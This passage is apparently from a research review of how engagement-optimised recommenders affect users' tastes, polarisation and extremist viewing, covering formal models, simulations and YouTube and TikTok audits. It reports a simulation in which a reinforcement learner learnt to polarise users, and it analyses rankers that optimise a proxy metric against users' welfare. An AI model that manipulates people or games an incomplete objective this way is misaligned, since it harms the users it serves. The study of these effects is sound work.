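The proof requires a catalogue varied enough to cover every feature in the model. Facebook, where most of the researchers worked, noted in its summary that the result holds "absent any external intervention". The proof also assumes that people reinforce their tastes, so it isn't evidence that they do. The paper leaves open how fast preferences grow. In the model, reinforcement fades once someone's opinion is firm, so growth could become very slow.

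The researchers also simulated a catalogue with a small share of problematic items. Even when these made up only 0.1% of it, they took a growing share of the recommendations for users inclined to like them. Ordinary items with similar features acted as a "bridge" to the problematic ones.

Facebook then ran a three-week trial with about 37,000 people in each of two groups. It selected users for whom videos with borderline nudity had made up, on average over a week, more than 25% of what they were shown. For one group, it cut these videos' ranking scores by 90%. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The ranker had apparently been showing these people so many of the videos that it reduced even their engagement. The trial didn't measure whether their tastes had changed, and the ranker may simply have overestimated from the start how much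 they liked the videos.

### More use and less value

Engagement can also mislead a firm when people's tastes stay the same and the firm cares only about their welfare. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it, although the guest would rather the host took it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

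In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive side carries on automatically. The authors call p the content's "moreishness". Otherwise the reflective side decides. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Time spent on the platform has a cost, W, which is what the user could have gained by doing something else. The averages for a visit are:

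items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the time the user wanted to spend, and the part with p covers the overrun, when the user loses W on each item and gets nothing back. The user's reflective side can foresee this, so the user doesn't open the app if the expected net value is negative. In the table, v is 1.5 and W is 1.

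| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Holds reflective interest for longer | 0.91 | 0 | 11 | 5.6 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Much more moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1.0 |
| At the limit | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

Visits lengthen from 10 items to 11 whether the content becomes better or just more moreish, so a firm that measures only visit length can't tell which has happened. If the firm keeps making the content more moreish, visits grow to 15 items and are then worth nothing to the user. Making it any more moreish causes the user to quit. This could explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

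Engagement isn't always a poor guide in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because moreish content may also be more valuable, and engagement and welfare can then rise together up to a point. The model treats the preferences of a user's reflective side as the real ones, which is debatable, since some people want an hour of mindless fun. But it gives YouTube a clear reason to supplement watch time with surveys. People could watch for longer because a video is better or because they keep watching for longer after they meant to stop, and they may be able to report which it was.

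In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that rankers favour users' impulsive side because impulsive reactions are quicker, more frequent and more alike from one person to the next, which makes them easier to predict. Lerman defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises and the human goals its predictions are meant to serve. Feedback loops and interactions among many users then strengthen the bias. On this account, neither more data nor a better model will solve the problem, because both improve the prediction of the wrong thing.

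Lerman makes this case from existing research and reports no new measurements. The paper applies the same explanation to polarisation, eating disorders and popularity rankings, and this breadth makes it hard to refute. Its central claim about objectives fits YouTube's 2019 trial, in which satisfaction rose much more than engagement. But both rose, so the mismatch may be small for some objectives.

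### The cost of an incomplete objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result about objectives that leave out something the designer cares about. In their recommendation example, the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the overall benefit is the sum of the four. To represent the limits on attention and screen space, they require the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100.

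Suppose a chronological feed scores 1 for revenue, 1 for quality, 7 for diversity and 7 for wellbeing, a total of 16. The firm then optimises only revenue and quality. At first everyone gains, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four scores are 5. But the optimiser continues because the firm's metric is still rising. It finishes with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and diversity and wellbeing at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the metric has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

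The theorem assumes that the designer always prefers more of each quality and that limited resources eventually force trade-offs between them. The objective covers only some of the qualities, nobody revises it, and the system optimises it as far as possible. If moving too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, optimisation will end with welfare below any level one chooses, provided that one of the omitted qualities can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if each further gain in a quality matters less and less relative to the resources it uses.

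The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, so a real ranker might never leave the early stage where everyone gains. Companies also revise their objectives, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time and then added surveys. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that revision improves welfare if the designer keeps updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time, and if the system changes things slowly and doesn't waste resources. Welfare also improves if the system can leave the qualities the objective omits exactly as they were. Both remedies are difficult for a social platform because someone has to track community wellbeing, which the paper calls extremely challenging to measure.

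Lerman is more pessimistic, arguing that adding terms to an engagement objective can't protect qualities such as diversity or stable preferences, and that regulators would have to limit the feedback loops themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results don't support so strong a conclusion, since a well-chosen revision of the objective does help in their model.

### Whether recommenders are an alignment problem

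AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon proposed work on recommenders partly because they expected it to help align more advanced AI. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disagreed. Shah sees the core of the problem as a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations, which recommenders don't do. Shah also doubted the evidence of harm, writing "who knows if there's a major problem with recommender systems or not". Polarisation may be rising for other reasons, and Shah considers armchair theories about questions this complicated barely better than guesses. The same objection could be made to the models of Jiang and Kalimeris, because their conclusions depend on assumptions about people that can't be checked mathematically.

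Those who think the comparison with alignment is fair point to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. These systems can find new sequences of actions that earn a reward, and they constantly encounter new users and videos. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis (Sparr, 2022), describes a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which opposing views made users more extreme. A simple reinforcement learner learnt to use this effect to polarise them. The simulation shows that a system can learn to polarise users without being programmed to, provided that users react in that way.

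A sceptic can reply that most reinforcement learners only repeat actions that earned a reward before, which is not planning. The system YouTube described in 2018 is also weak evidence for deliberate manipulation, because it counted rewards over hours, not months.

Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. If it covers any system that optimises the wrong objective, recommenders are a good example, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call them perhaps the clearest demonstration. A narrower definition would require a system that plans to influence people, and YouTube's published designs don't show one. The distinction affects what a firm should try. Shortening the period over which a ranker counts rewards would remove its direct incentive to change users over months, but it would not prevent the drift that Jiang and colleagues found with a ranker that optimised only for the next click.

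## Models and simulations of how users' reactions spread through a feed

On a platform with many users, a social cascade can fill feeds with extreme posts even if nobody's opinions or tastes change, because the ranker shows other users the posts chosen by those who react most.

### A cascade in which nobody changes their mind

Suppose 100 people use a feed with two kinds of political post, moderate and extreme. Eighty of them like 5% of the moderate posts they see and never like an extreme post. The other 20 like 40% of the extreme posts they see and never like a moderate one. Everyone sees two new posts in each round. In the first round they see one of each kind, so moderate posts get 80 × 0.05 = 4 likes and extreme posts get 20 × 0.40 = 8.

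The ranker then divides the next round's 200 displays in proportion to those likes and shows everyone the same mix. Extreme posts earned 8 of the 12 likes, so they get two thirds of the displays. This brings them more likes, and the cycle repeats.

| Round | Extreme posts' share of displays | Likes for moderate posts | Likes for extreme posts | Total likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
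| 2 | 2/3 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 8/9 | 0.9 | 14.2 | 15.1 |

An extreme post gets twice as many likes per display, so the ratio of extreme to moderate displays doubles every round. Total likes rise towards 16, so the ranker is improving by that measure, but 80 of the 100 viewers mostly see posts they never like. Anyone who judged public opinion by the feed would think it was far more extreme than it is.

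The minority wins because it reacts eight times as often, which more than makes up for being outnumbered four to one. If the 20 liked only 20% of extreme posts, both kinds of post would earn likes at the same rate and the mix would never change. Below that rate, moderate posts would take over. The platform can also weaken the cascade. If it split half of the displays equally between the two kinds and allocated the other half by likes, the extreme share would settle at about 64%.

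A personalised ranker would get more likes than this one, which ranks posts by overall popularity. By showing the 80 users only moderate posts and the 20 users only extreme posts, it would get 8 + 16 = 24 likes per round. Extreme posts would then make up only a fifth of all displays, but the two groups would see none of the same posts. The two designs therefore polarise in different senses, because ranking by overall popularity makes everyone's feed more extreme, while personalisation separates the audiences.

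### The weight on likes and shares

In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) analysed a fuller version of this cascade. People in their model want to learn about something uncertain, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. People's initial beliefs and the positions of news items each follow a bell curve centred on the truth. A headline shows which side an item is on, but people have to click to find out how far to that side it is. Most people prefer to click on items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top.

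After clicking, some people "highlight" (like or share) the item, but only if it is close to what they already believe. A click adds 1 point to the item's popularity and a highlight adds a further η points, so η is the weight the platform gives to likes and shares relative to clicks. The ranker puts the most popular items first, and the next person sees the new order.

The model also assumes that people with more extreme beliefs are more likely to highlight. In its simplest version, the probability that someone is a person who highlights at all is:

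1 − e^(−z²/2)

Here z is the distance of the person's belief from the centre, in standard deviations. The probability is zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. Few people are as far out as two, so highlighters are most numerous about 1.2 standard deviations from the centre, on either side.

Once many people have used the feed, the clicks on items at position y are roughly proportional to:

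(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

The term f(y) is how common such items are, and μ(y) is how many highlights they would attract if ranking played no part. When η is zero, clicks follow the supply of items, which clusters around the truth, but when η is large, clicks follow the highlights, which form two humps. In simulations, when η was raised from 0 to 100, the model's measure of the gap between the two sides' reading rose from 1.8 to 2.8, and the average distance between the items they read and the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6.

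Engagement also rises, so the platform and the public want different values of η. Germano and colleagues proved that all three quantities increase with η if items' positions are no more spread out than people's beliefs and if an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity, which their simulations supported. They suggest taxing platforms for each like or share, which would make a high η less profitable. In a version with personalised rankings, giving more weight to reactions from like-minded people also raised engagement and widened the gap between the two sides.

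These results depend on who does the highlighting. If people at the centre highlight as readily as people at the ends, a higher η still raises engagement, but it now moves clicks towards the truth and narrows the gap, because most people are near the centre. To support their assumption that people at the ends highlight more readily, Germano and colleagues cite a study of over 10 million American Facebook users. Shares of political and national news were concentrated at the two ideological ends, while shares of sport and entertainment were not, so the same weight on shares could be harmful for political content but not for topics such as recipes.

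In this model, "polarisation" means a gap in what people read, and the model leaves out how reading changes their beliefs. To study opinions, the researchers used Italian and US surveys taken before and after Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" change in 2018. After the change, people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information became more likely than non-users to report extreme positions, and their affective polarisation rose relative to that of non-users. This fits the model, but people chose their own news sources, so anything else that affected internet users differently in 2018, such as Italy's general election that March, could have produced the same pattern. Laboratory experiments can test the effects of popularity ranking on people more directly.

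### Authors who follow their audience

That model has a fixed supply of news items, whereas YouTube's reply girls and Poland's political parties changed what they made to suit the ranking. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that changes its users and creators at the same time.

One model represents users and creators as arrows of equal length, whose directions stand for the users' tastes and the creators' styles. A user likes a creator if the angle between their arrows is less than 90 degrees, and dislikes them if it is more. At each step, the recommender shows each user one creator, and is more likely to pick one who matches the user well. The user's arrow then turns towards a creator they like, or away from one they dislike. Each creator's arrow turns towards the viewers who liked the work and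 away from those who did not.

Lin and colleagues proved that, from almost any starting point, all users and creators will end up arbitrarily close to a single direction or to two exactly opposite ones. The theorem requires that every creator keeps at least some fixed chance of reaching every user, and that each item a user likes or dislikes moves that user by more than a negligible amount. Users must also not change too fast, and creators must change at no more than half the users' rate.

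The proof shows that from almost any state, some finite sequence of recommendations would lead to a state with one or two clusters, which the system never leaves. Since every recommendation has some chance of happening, such a sequence will eventually occur, but it could take a very long time. For 100 users and 50 creators, with typical settings, the proof guarantees a probability of only about 1 in 10^257 for each step of the sequence. A single cluster also satisfies the theorem, so universal agreement counts as a form of polarisation.

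The simulations are a better guide to speed. With those numbers of users and creators, the system moved towards one or two clusters within 1,000 steps in nearly every experiment, even though the simulated users did not meet all of the theorem's conditions. Polarisation was weaker when some of a user's features, such as age, were fixed. Lin and colleagues suggest this is one reason real platforms are less polarised than their theorem predicts.

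Common ways of adding variety fail in this model. A platform might mix in random recommendations, or give a bonus to items unlike those the user has recently seen. Both leave every creator with a chance of reaching every user, so the theorem still applies. Random recommendations also give creators overlapping audiences, which pull their work in similar directions. Users who dislike an unfamiliar item move further away from it.

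Showing each user only the few best-matched creators can prevent this outcome, because other creators then have no chance of reaching that user. Groups of creators can keep separate audiences indefinitely. The table gives results from simulations with 50 creators.

| Creators each user could be shown | Tendency to form one or two clusters (1 is complete) | Variety among creators | Variety in each user's recommendations |
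|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Best 10 | 0.50 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Best 5 | 0.35 | 1.31 | 0.00 |
| Best 1 | 0.27 | 1.40 | 0.00 |

The last column shows that each user sees almost no variety, even though the platform as a whole supports many styles. Someone worried about filter bubbles would therefore choose the top row over the bottom one, which suits those who are more worried about two hostile camps.

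Creators can also respond by leaving. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example with two groups of 100 users and one group of 10. If the recommender shows every group its favourite creator, the small group's favourite reaches only 10 of the 210 users, or about 5%. Creators who reach less than about 10% are likely to quit, so the small group loses content it values at 0.9 and is left with content it values at 0.2. Guaranteeing creators a minimum audience, scaled to how many people value their work, can keep the niche creator on the platform, though it makes the recommendations modestly worse for other users in the short term.

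### Rules for how opinions change

To say anything about opinions, a model needs a rule for how people respond to what they see. De Pasquale and colleagues use a simple one, in which the user moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each recommended item:

new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × item's position

A user's opinion x moves a fraction α of the way towards the position r of the item shown, so xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + αrₜ. Opinions and positions run from 0 to 1. In one example, the recommender shows an item at 1 to anyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and an item at 0 to everyone else, on the assumption that people engage with what they agree with.

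If two people start with opinions of 0.52 and 0.48, and α is 0.1, their opinions after ten recommendations will be about 0.83 and 0.17. The gap between them will have grown from 0.04 to 0.67. With more recommendations, their opinions will approach 1 and 0.

De Pasquale and colleagues then replaced some of the recommendations with random ones. In simulations of 100 people over 30 steps, adding more random items reduced both polarisation and engagement. The drop in polarisation can be small. If one item in five is random, the average item shown to someone on the upper side is at 0.9, so that person's opinion will hover around there. The eventual gap between the two people shrinks from 1 to about 0.8.

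Random variety therefore reduces polarisation in this model, whereas Lin and colleagues found that it guarantees polarisation. The difference comes largely from the researchers' assumptions about people. Users move closer to an unwelcome item in De Pasquale's model and away from it in Lin's. Both models are mathematically sound, but neither contains data on which reaction is more common. People may well react in both ways depending on the item, which could be a dull article about tax or an insult.

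The assumption about what users engage with matters just as much. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content they find offensive or enraging. A ranker that learned this would show people posts from the other side because they provoke replies. Those posts would bring the two sides together under the rule of attraction but drive them apart under Lin's rule. So knowing that a platform promotes anger isn't enough to predict whether opinions will diverge.

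Engineers also use control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, to study what a platform should optimise if it knows that its choices affect opinions. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, give the recommender a score that rewards engagement and penalises side effects including polarisation, movement away from the opinions people would have held without the recommender, excessive exposure, and items far from the user's present view. In their model, users also influence their neighbours in the network and are partly anchored to their original beliefs.

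Including a penalty for polarisation doesn't by itself make the recommender safe. Mariano and Frasca derived a condition on the weights that keeps the problem well behaved. If the four penalties just listed each have a weight of 1, the condition holds as long as the weight on engagement is below about 2.9. Above that, several things can go wrong. In one of their examples, a best policy exists, but opinions grow without limit under it. In another, policies can get arbitrarily close to the best possible score, but none reaches it. In a third, the best policy does nothing about opinions diverging in one direction, because the score doesn't measure that direction.

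Real opinions can't grow without limit, so the first example is best read as a warning that opinions would move to the edge of their range. The model also assumes that the platform knows exactly what everyone thinks and who influences whom. It is useful in practice because it shows that the size of a penalty matters relative to the reward for engagement, and that a platform can include the right terms in its objective but give them badly wrong weights.

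Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, tried to use people's social networks to counter opinion clustering. They simulated 600 users and 50 creators with opinions on two topics. Each user was influenced by about 11 others and by the creators they watched. When the recommender favoured creators closest to the user's own opinion, users gathered in tight clusters around creators.

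The alternative recommender targets the average opinion of the user and the people connected to them, up to a chosen number of links away. Including people up to three links away sharply reduced the clustering while satisfaction stayed high. Extending this to six links reduced the clustering further but made users much less satisfied. The model measures satisfaction by how close the content is to the user's opinion, so it excludes the possibility that someone enjoys being challenged. The researchers also ran the model on the real friendship network of 4,039 Facebook users, but they had to invent the users' opinions.

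Schüepp and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both found that showing people their closest matches produces many small clusters, though they appear to disagree about whether to do it. Lin and colleagues count the clusters as an improvement because their alternative is two opposed camps, while Schüepp and colleagues count them as the harm. A platform would have to decide which kind of division it wants to avoid before using either result.

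### Effects that take time to appear

Simulations can cover years of simulated time, so they can help study effects that a short study would miss, such as those involved in the "diversity paradox". Some studies have found that recommenders broaden what each person consumes while concentrating total demand on fewer items, but others have found that individuals' choices narrow.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm to simulate two years of further choices under eight recommenders. They retrained each recommender every month on the choices made so far. In different runs, the simulated users took 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of their choices from the recommendations and made the rest themselves.

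At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. The effect on individual Amazon users was weaker. Yet total demand on Amazon generally became more concentrated as reliance grew, which is the paradox earlier studies described. Under one recommender, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance. Coffee, the best-selling item, sold 36% more when users took 80% of their choices from that recommender than when they took 20%.

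When the researchers followed each group over time, the diversity of individual users' choices fell steadily at every level of reliance on recommendations. Heavy users started with more diverse choices, but theirs narrowed too, so comparing the groups only at the end would have hidden the decline.

The recommenders did not cause all of this narrowing, because the model builds in some repetition. At the lowest level of reliance, users ignored the recommendations altogether. When users chose for themselves, 40% of the items they considered came from their own past favourites and another 40% from the most popular items overall. The simulation also measures purchases and listening, and its results for Amazon are close to the opposite of a filter bubble, since full reliance on three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between different customers' purchases.

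Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated opinions to find out whether people separate before or after their views diverge. Each of their 500 users had an opinion between −1 and 1 and followed about 15 others. Users shifted their opinions towards posts within 0.45 of their own and ignored the rest. They could also unfollow someone they disagreed with and follow the author of a recommended post they agreed with.

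The researchers compared a recommender that showed posts closest to the user's opinion with one that showed posts by people with whom the user had many contacts in common. Neither ranked posts by engagement. When users changed their opinions and their contacts at similar rates, the opinion-based recommender tended to split the network before opinions diverged. The order depends on how quickly opinions change relative to contacts. If opinions change slowly, users can replace the people they disagree with before those people influence them.

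Networks that first separated almost always reached a consensus later without reposting, but with it a significant share ended with two or more opposed groups. Reposts carried posts beyond the original poster's followers and exposed small disagreements that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In these networks, reposting led to 34% more unfollowing.

If real networks behave this way, a survey taken soon after a platform changes its feed could find no effect on opinions even though the network had already begun to split. But the model is weak evidence that ranking is the cause. Zhao and colleagues calculated the pull on users' opinions under both recommenders and under random recommendations, and it was nearly identical in all three cases. It depended mainly on how opinions were already distributed.

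### Simulated users built from language models

In all these models, researchers had to write the rule for how a user reacts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, instead used language models to simulate the users of a simple platform, where they could post, repost and follow one another. Even without engagement ranking, users formed most of their contacts within their own political side, a small number of accounts attracted much of the attention, and posts from more partisan users spread further. Chronological feeds and other proposed remedies brought modest improvements at best.

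This makes it harder to argue from a divided network to a harmful ranker, since following and reposting may be enough to produce the division. Engagement ranking may still make matters worse. Even without a ranker, the simulated users may repeat habits that ranking helped to create, because language models learn from text that includes a great deal of social media, much of it written on platforms that already rewarded engagement.

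Researchers can check simulated users by comparing them with people. A matching human experiment would be very hard to run for *Can We Fix Social Media?*, which concerns whole networks, but narrower comparisons are possible. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation in which 13,835 language-model users reacted to real posts from X over 20 steps. Moving verified news higher in the feed raised engagement with news more than adding news or using celebrities as sources did. The researchers compared the result for adding news with a human study and found effects in the same direction. They propose using such simulations as an early check before trials on people.

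Agreement on that result is encouraging for predictions about news engagement, but it supports predictions about polarisation much less, because a simulation can correctly predict which articles people click on without predicting how their feelings about the other party change.

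## Audits and viewing records of what YouTube recommends

Simulations show what a recommender could do if people reacted in an assumed way. YouTube doesn't publish its recommendations, so outsiders have to collect them to learn what it recommends in practice. Chaslot and Tufekci did this on a small scale before 2019. Larger studies have since looked for the "rabbit hole", a path of recommendations that leads someone to steadily more extreme videos. They have mostly used three designs, each suited to a different question.

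A crawl is a program that opens video pages without logging in and records the suggestions beside each video. It shows what YouTube recommends to a viewer it has no data on. Researchers also use automated accounts, often called sock puppets, which first watch a chosen set of videos, to see how the recommendations respond to a viewing history. Neither method can show how many people follow a given series of recommendations. Measuring that requires records of real viewing, usually from volunteers who let a company or a browser extension log the pages they open. These records show what people watched, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else.

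### The crawls of 2019

The first large crawl, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), tested a popular claim that YouTube's viewers move in stages towards white supremacism. It sorted political channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and gender. The "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but rejected the label, and the "Alt-right" promoted them. The study also included some media channels for comparison, for a total of 349 channels and more than 72 million comments.

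Between May and July 2019, the researchers recorded over 2 million recommended videos and about 10,000 recommended channels. They simulated a viewer who starts at one channel and follows five recommendations at random. The table shows the approximate chance that this viewer comes across at least one channel of the more extreme kind.

| Start and destination | Following recommended channels | Following recommended videos |
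|---|---|---|
| Media to Alt-lite | just under 1% | 1.5% |
| Intellectual Dark Web to Alt-lite | 25% | 7% |
| Alt-lite to Alt-right | 4% | 0.05% |

Recommendations could lead a viewer to Alt-right channels, but they rarely did, and almost never when the viewer followed only suggested videos. Even the figures for suggested videos are probably too high, because more than three quarters of the recommended videos came from channels outside the collection, and the simulated viewer never chose those.

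The comments gave stronger evidence that people were moving. Among those who commented on only a few Alt-right videos in 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented only on Alt-lite channels and 7.6% only on the Intellectual Dark Web. Former commenters on media channels never made up more than 6% of the Alt-right's commenters. These percentages are shares of the Alt-right's audience, so they make the movement seem larger than it would as a share of the milder channels' audience. If the milder channels had 100,000 commenters and the Alt-right had 2,500, 30% of the Alt-right's commenters would be 750 people, or 0.75% of the milder audience. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the comments don't show why anyone moved.

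Four months later, *Algorithmic Extremism* (Ledwich and Zaitsev, 2019) reported a second crawl that seemed to contradict the first. Ledwich and Zaitsev labelled 816 political channels, most with over 10,000 subscribers, and estimated how often YouTube sent viewers between the different kinds. Mainstream outlets and large partisan channels gained from this traffic, while conspiracy and white nationalist channels received almost none. YouTube showed viewers of conspiracy channels 5.5 million more recommendations for partisan right-wing channels than it showed viewers of those channels for conspiracy channels. Fox News received over half of all recommendations to the partisan right-wing group. Small left-wing channels were also at a disadvantage. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube's recommender "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content.

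Ledwich and Zaitsev also doubted that comments measure radicalisation. Few viewers comment (a Jordan Peterson video with 4.7 million views had about 10,000 comments), and some who do are trying to start an argument. Ribeiro's team had already checked for the second problem by reading 900 comments, and found only five that criticised the video. This is fair evidence that commenters were mostly sympathetic, but it doesn't show that they are typical of viewers who don't comment.

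A more serious weakness of the second crawl was that it recorded what YouTube showed an anonymous visitor, and its authors assumed that people with accounts would see something similar. In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann objected that the purpose of a recommender is to tailor suggestions to each person, and that YouTube's engineers had described how theirs used viewing history. McCann would have limited the conclusion to people new to the platform. The same limit applies to the first crawl, whose authors stated it more plainly.

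The two crawls are easier to reconcile than the dispute over them suggests. One measured whether a path existed, and the other measured the net flow of recommendations. YouTube could send most viewers towards Fox News and still send a few towards white nationalists. Both crawls found that it rarely suggested the most extreme videos to a viewer with no watch history.

The shift towards established news outlets may not occur everywhere. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, audited YouTube's French news section from January 2022 until the first round of the presidential election that April. In over 12,000 sessions, a program with no viewing history picked a news video at random and let YouTube play four more. From the first video to the fifth, recommendations of television channels fell from about 96,000 to 74,000, while those of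 creators native to YouTube, including politicians, rose from 51,000 to 65,000.

Among politicians, the extremes dominated from the first step. About 88,000 recommendations went to far-left politicians and 15,000 to far-right ones, compared with roughly 1,000 for the moderate left, centre and moderate right combined. The paper also gives a far-left total of 444,116, but this exceeds its count for all YouTube-native creators, so the smaller figures are safer to use. The imbalance is large, but the ranker may not have caused it. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whom the researchers class as far left, was already prominent on YouTube, and only two of the 1,000 most recommended sources belonged to centrist politicians. If moderates posted few videos that anyone wanted to watch, a ranker with no political bias could produce much the same result. Figeac and colleagues say their design can't separate the effect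 of the ranking from the effect of which videos were available.

### Accounts with a viewing history

Automated accounts offered a way to answer McCann's objection. An early test, *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, used them on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Only YouTube promoted extreme material to accounts that had already engaged with it.

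The largest test came in 2023, when Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, reported on 100,000 sock puppets. Each one watched 100 videos from a single political category, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded its homepage and let it follow a trail of "up next" suggestions. To place each video, they looked at who had shared it on Twitter and counted the well-known partisans those people followed:

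slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

R is the number of right-wing partisans followed by a video's sharers, and L is the number of left-wing ones. A video whose sharers followed 30 on the right and 10 on the left would have a slant of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5, which counts as right but not very right.

YouTube's recommendations mostly matched the videos each account was trained on. The top homepage suggestion was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. Across the first eight suggestions, these figures dropped to 48% and 33.6%, so partisan accounts also saw many videos from elsewhere on the spectrum. For accounts trained on centrist videos, the top suggestion leaned right about 44% of the time and left about a quarter of the time.

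Recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme further along the trail, which is evidence against a rabbit hole in the usual sense. But a growing share came from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic, especially for the very-right accounts. That share never exceeded 2.5%, yet 36.1% of all accounts received at least one such recommendation, which is possible because each trail contained many recommendations. If each recommendation independently has a 2.5% chance of being problematic, someone who sees 20 of them has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one that is. The list was also broad, covering the Intellectual Dark Web as well as QAnon and white nationalist channels, so many of these recommendations may have been for podcasts that few people would call extremist.

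Real people rarely watch 100 partisan videos in a row; they also watch videos about music, football and appliance repair. An audit that uses such a history shows how the recommender reacts to a strong signal, but it probably overstates how much partisan content the recommender shows to someone with mixed interests.

YouTube's recommendations may also depend on what people do on other sites. Google's tracking software runs on many news sites, and its privacy policy allows it to use what people do there to personalise its other services. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations*, had 100 automated browsers visit news articles and then return to YouTube. In Chrome, which allowed the tracking, recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale where 1 means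 the same meaning. There was no such increase in Brave, which blocks tracking. The effect is tiny, and a video that debunks a false claim also resembles it, so this is only a preliminary sign that reading elsewhere affects YouTube's suggestions. If it does, audits whose sock puppets never leave YouTube omit some of the data that shapes real people's recommendations.

An audit of TikTok suggests that a video's subject affects recommendations as much as its slant does. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) trained accounts on one contested subject each, then had them watch any videos TikTok offered on that subject or on cooking. Over 15 days, the eight accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 political videos. The eight interested in the flat earth received 735 on that subject, those interested in vaccines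 126, and those interested in climate change only 6. Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds of these last three groups. Vaccines and US politics had similarly popular hashtags, so popularity alone doesn't explain the gap between them. An engagement ranker, or a firm's adjustments to it, can evidently recommend far more videos on one contested subject than on another. Findings about partisan videos on YouTube may therefore not apply to medical misinformation there.

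### What people watched in 2020

Viewing records can show whether people follow the paths that audits find. The most informative ones come from Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They recruited 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension logged the pages people opened and, unlike earlier viewing records, the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers oversampled people with high racial or gender resentment, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

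They looked at extremist channels and at "alternative" ones, roughly those that other researchers call anti-woke. Over the study, 15.4% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6.1% watched at least one extremist video. Only 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. That 0.6% is about seven people, so the details of extremist viewing come from very few viewers.

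Most of these viewers already subscribed to such channels. Subscribers to an extremist channel accounted for 54.7% of views of that channel's videos, and people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of all extremist views. By comparison, people who subscribed to at least one mainstream media channel accounted for about 62% of mainstream media views. Links from outside YouTube, including search engines and other social networks, led to 46.6% of extremist views, 52.4% of alternative views and about 41% of views of everything else, so they are less distinctive of extreme viewing than subscriptions are.

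Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes. To define them, they started with every case in which someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, and added one condition at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was more extreme than the video before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
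| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
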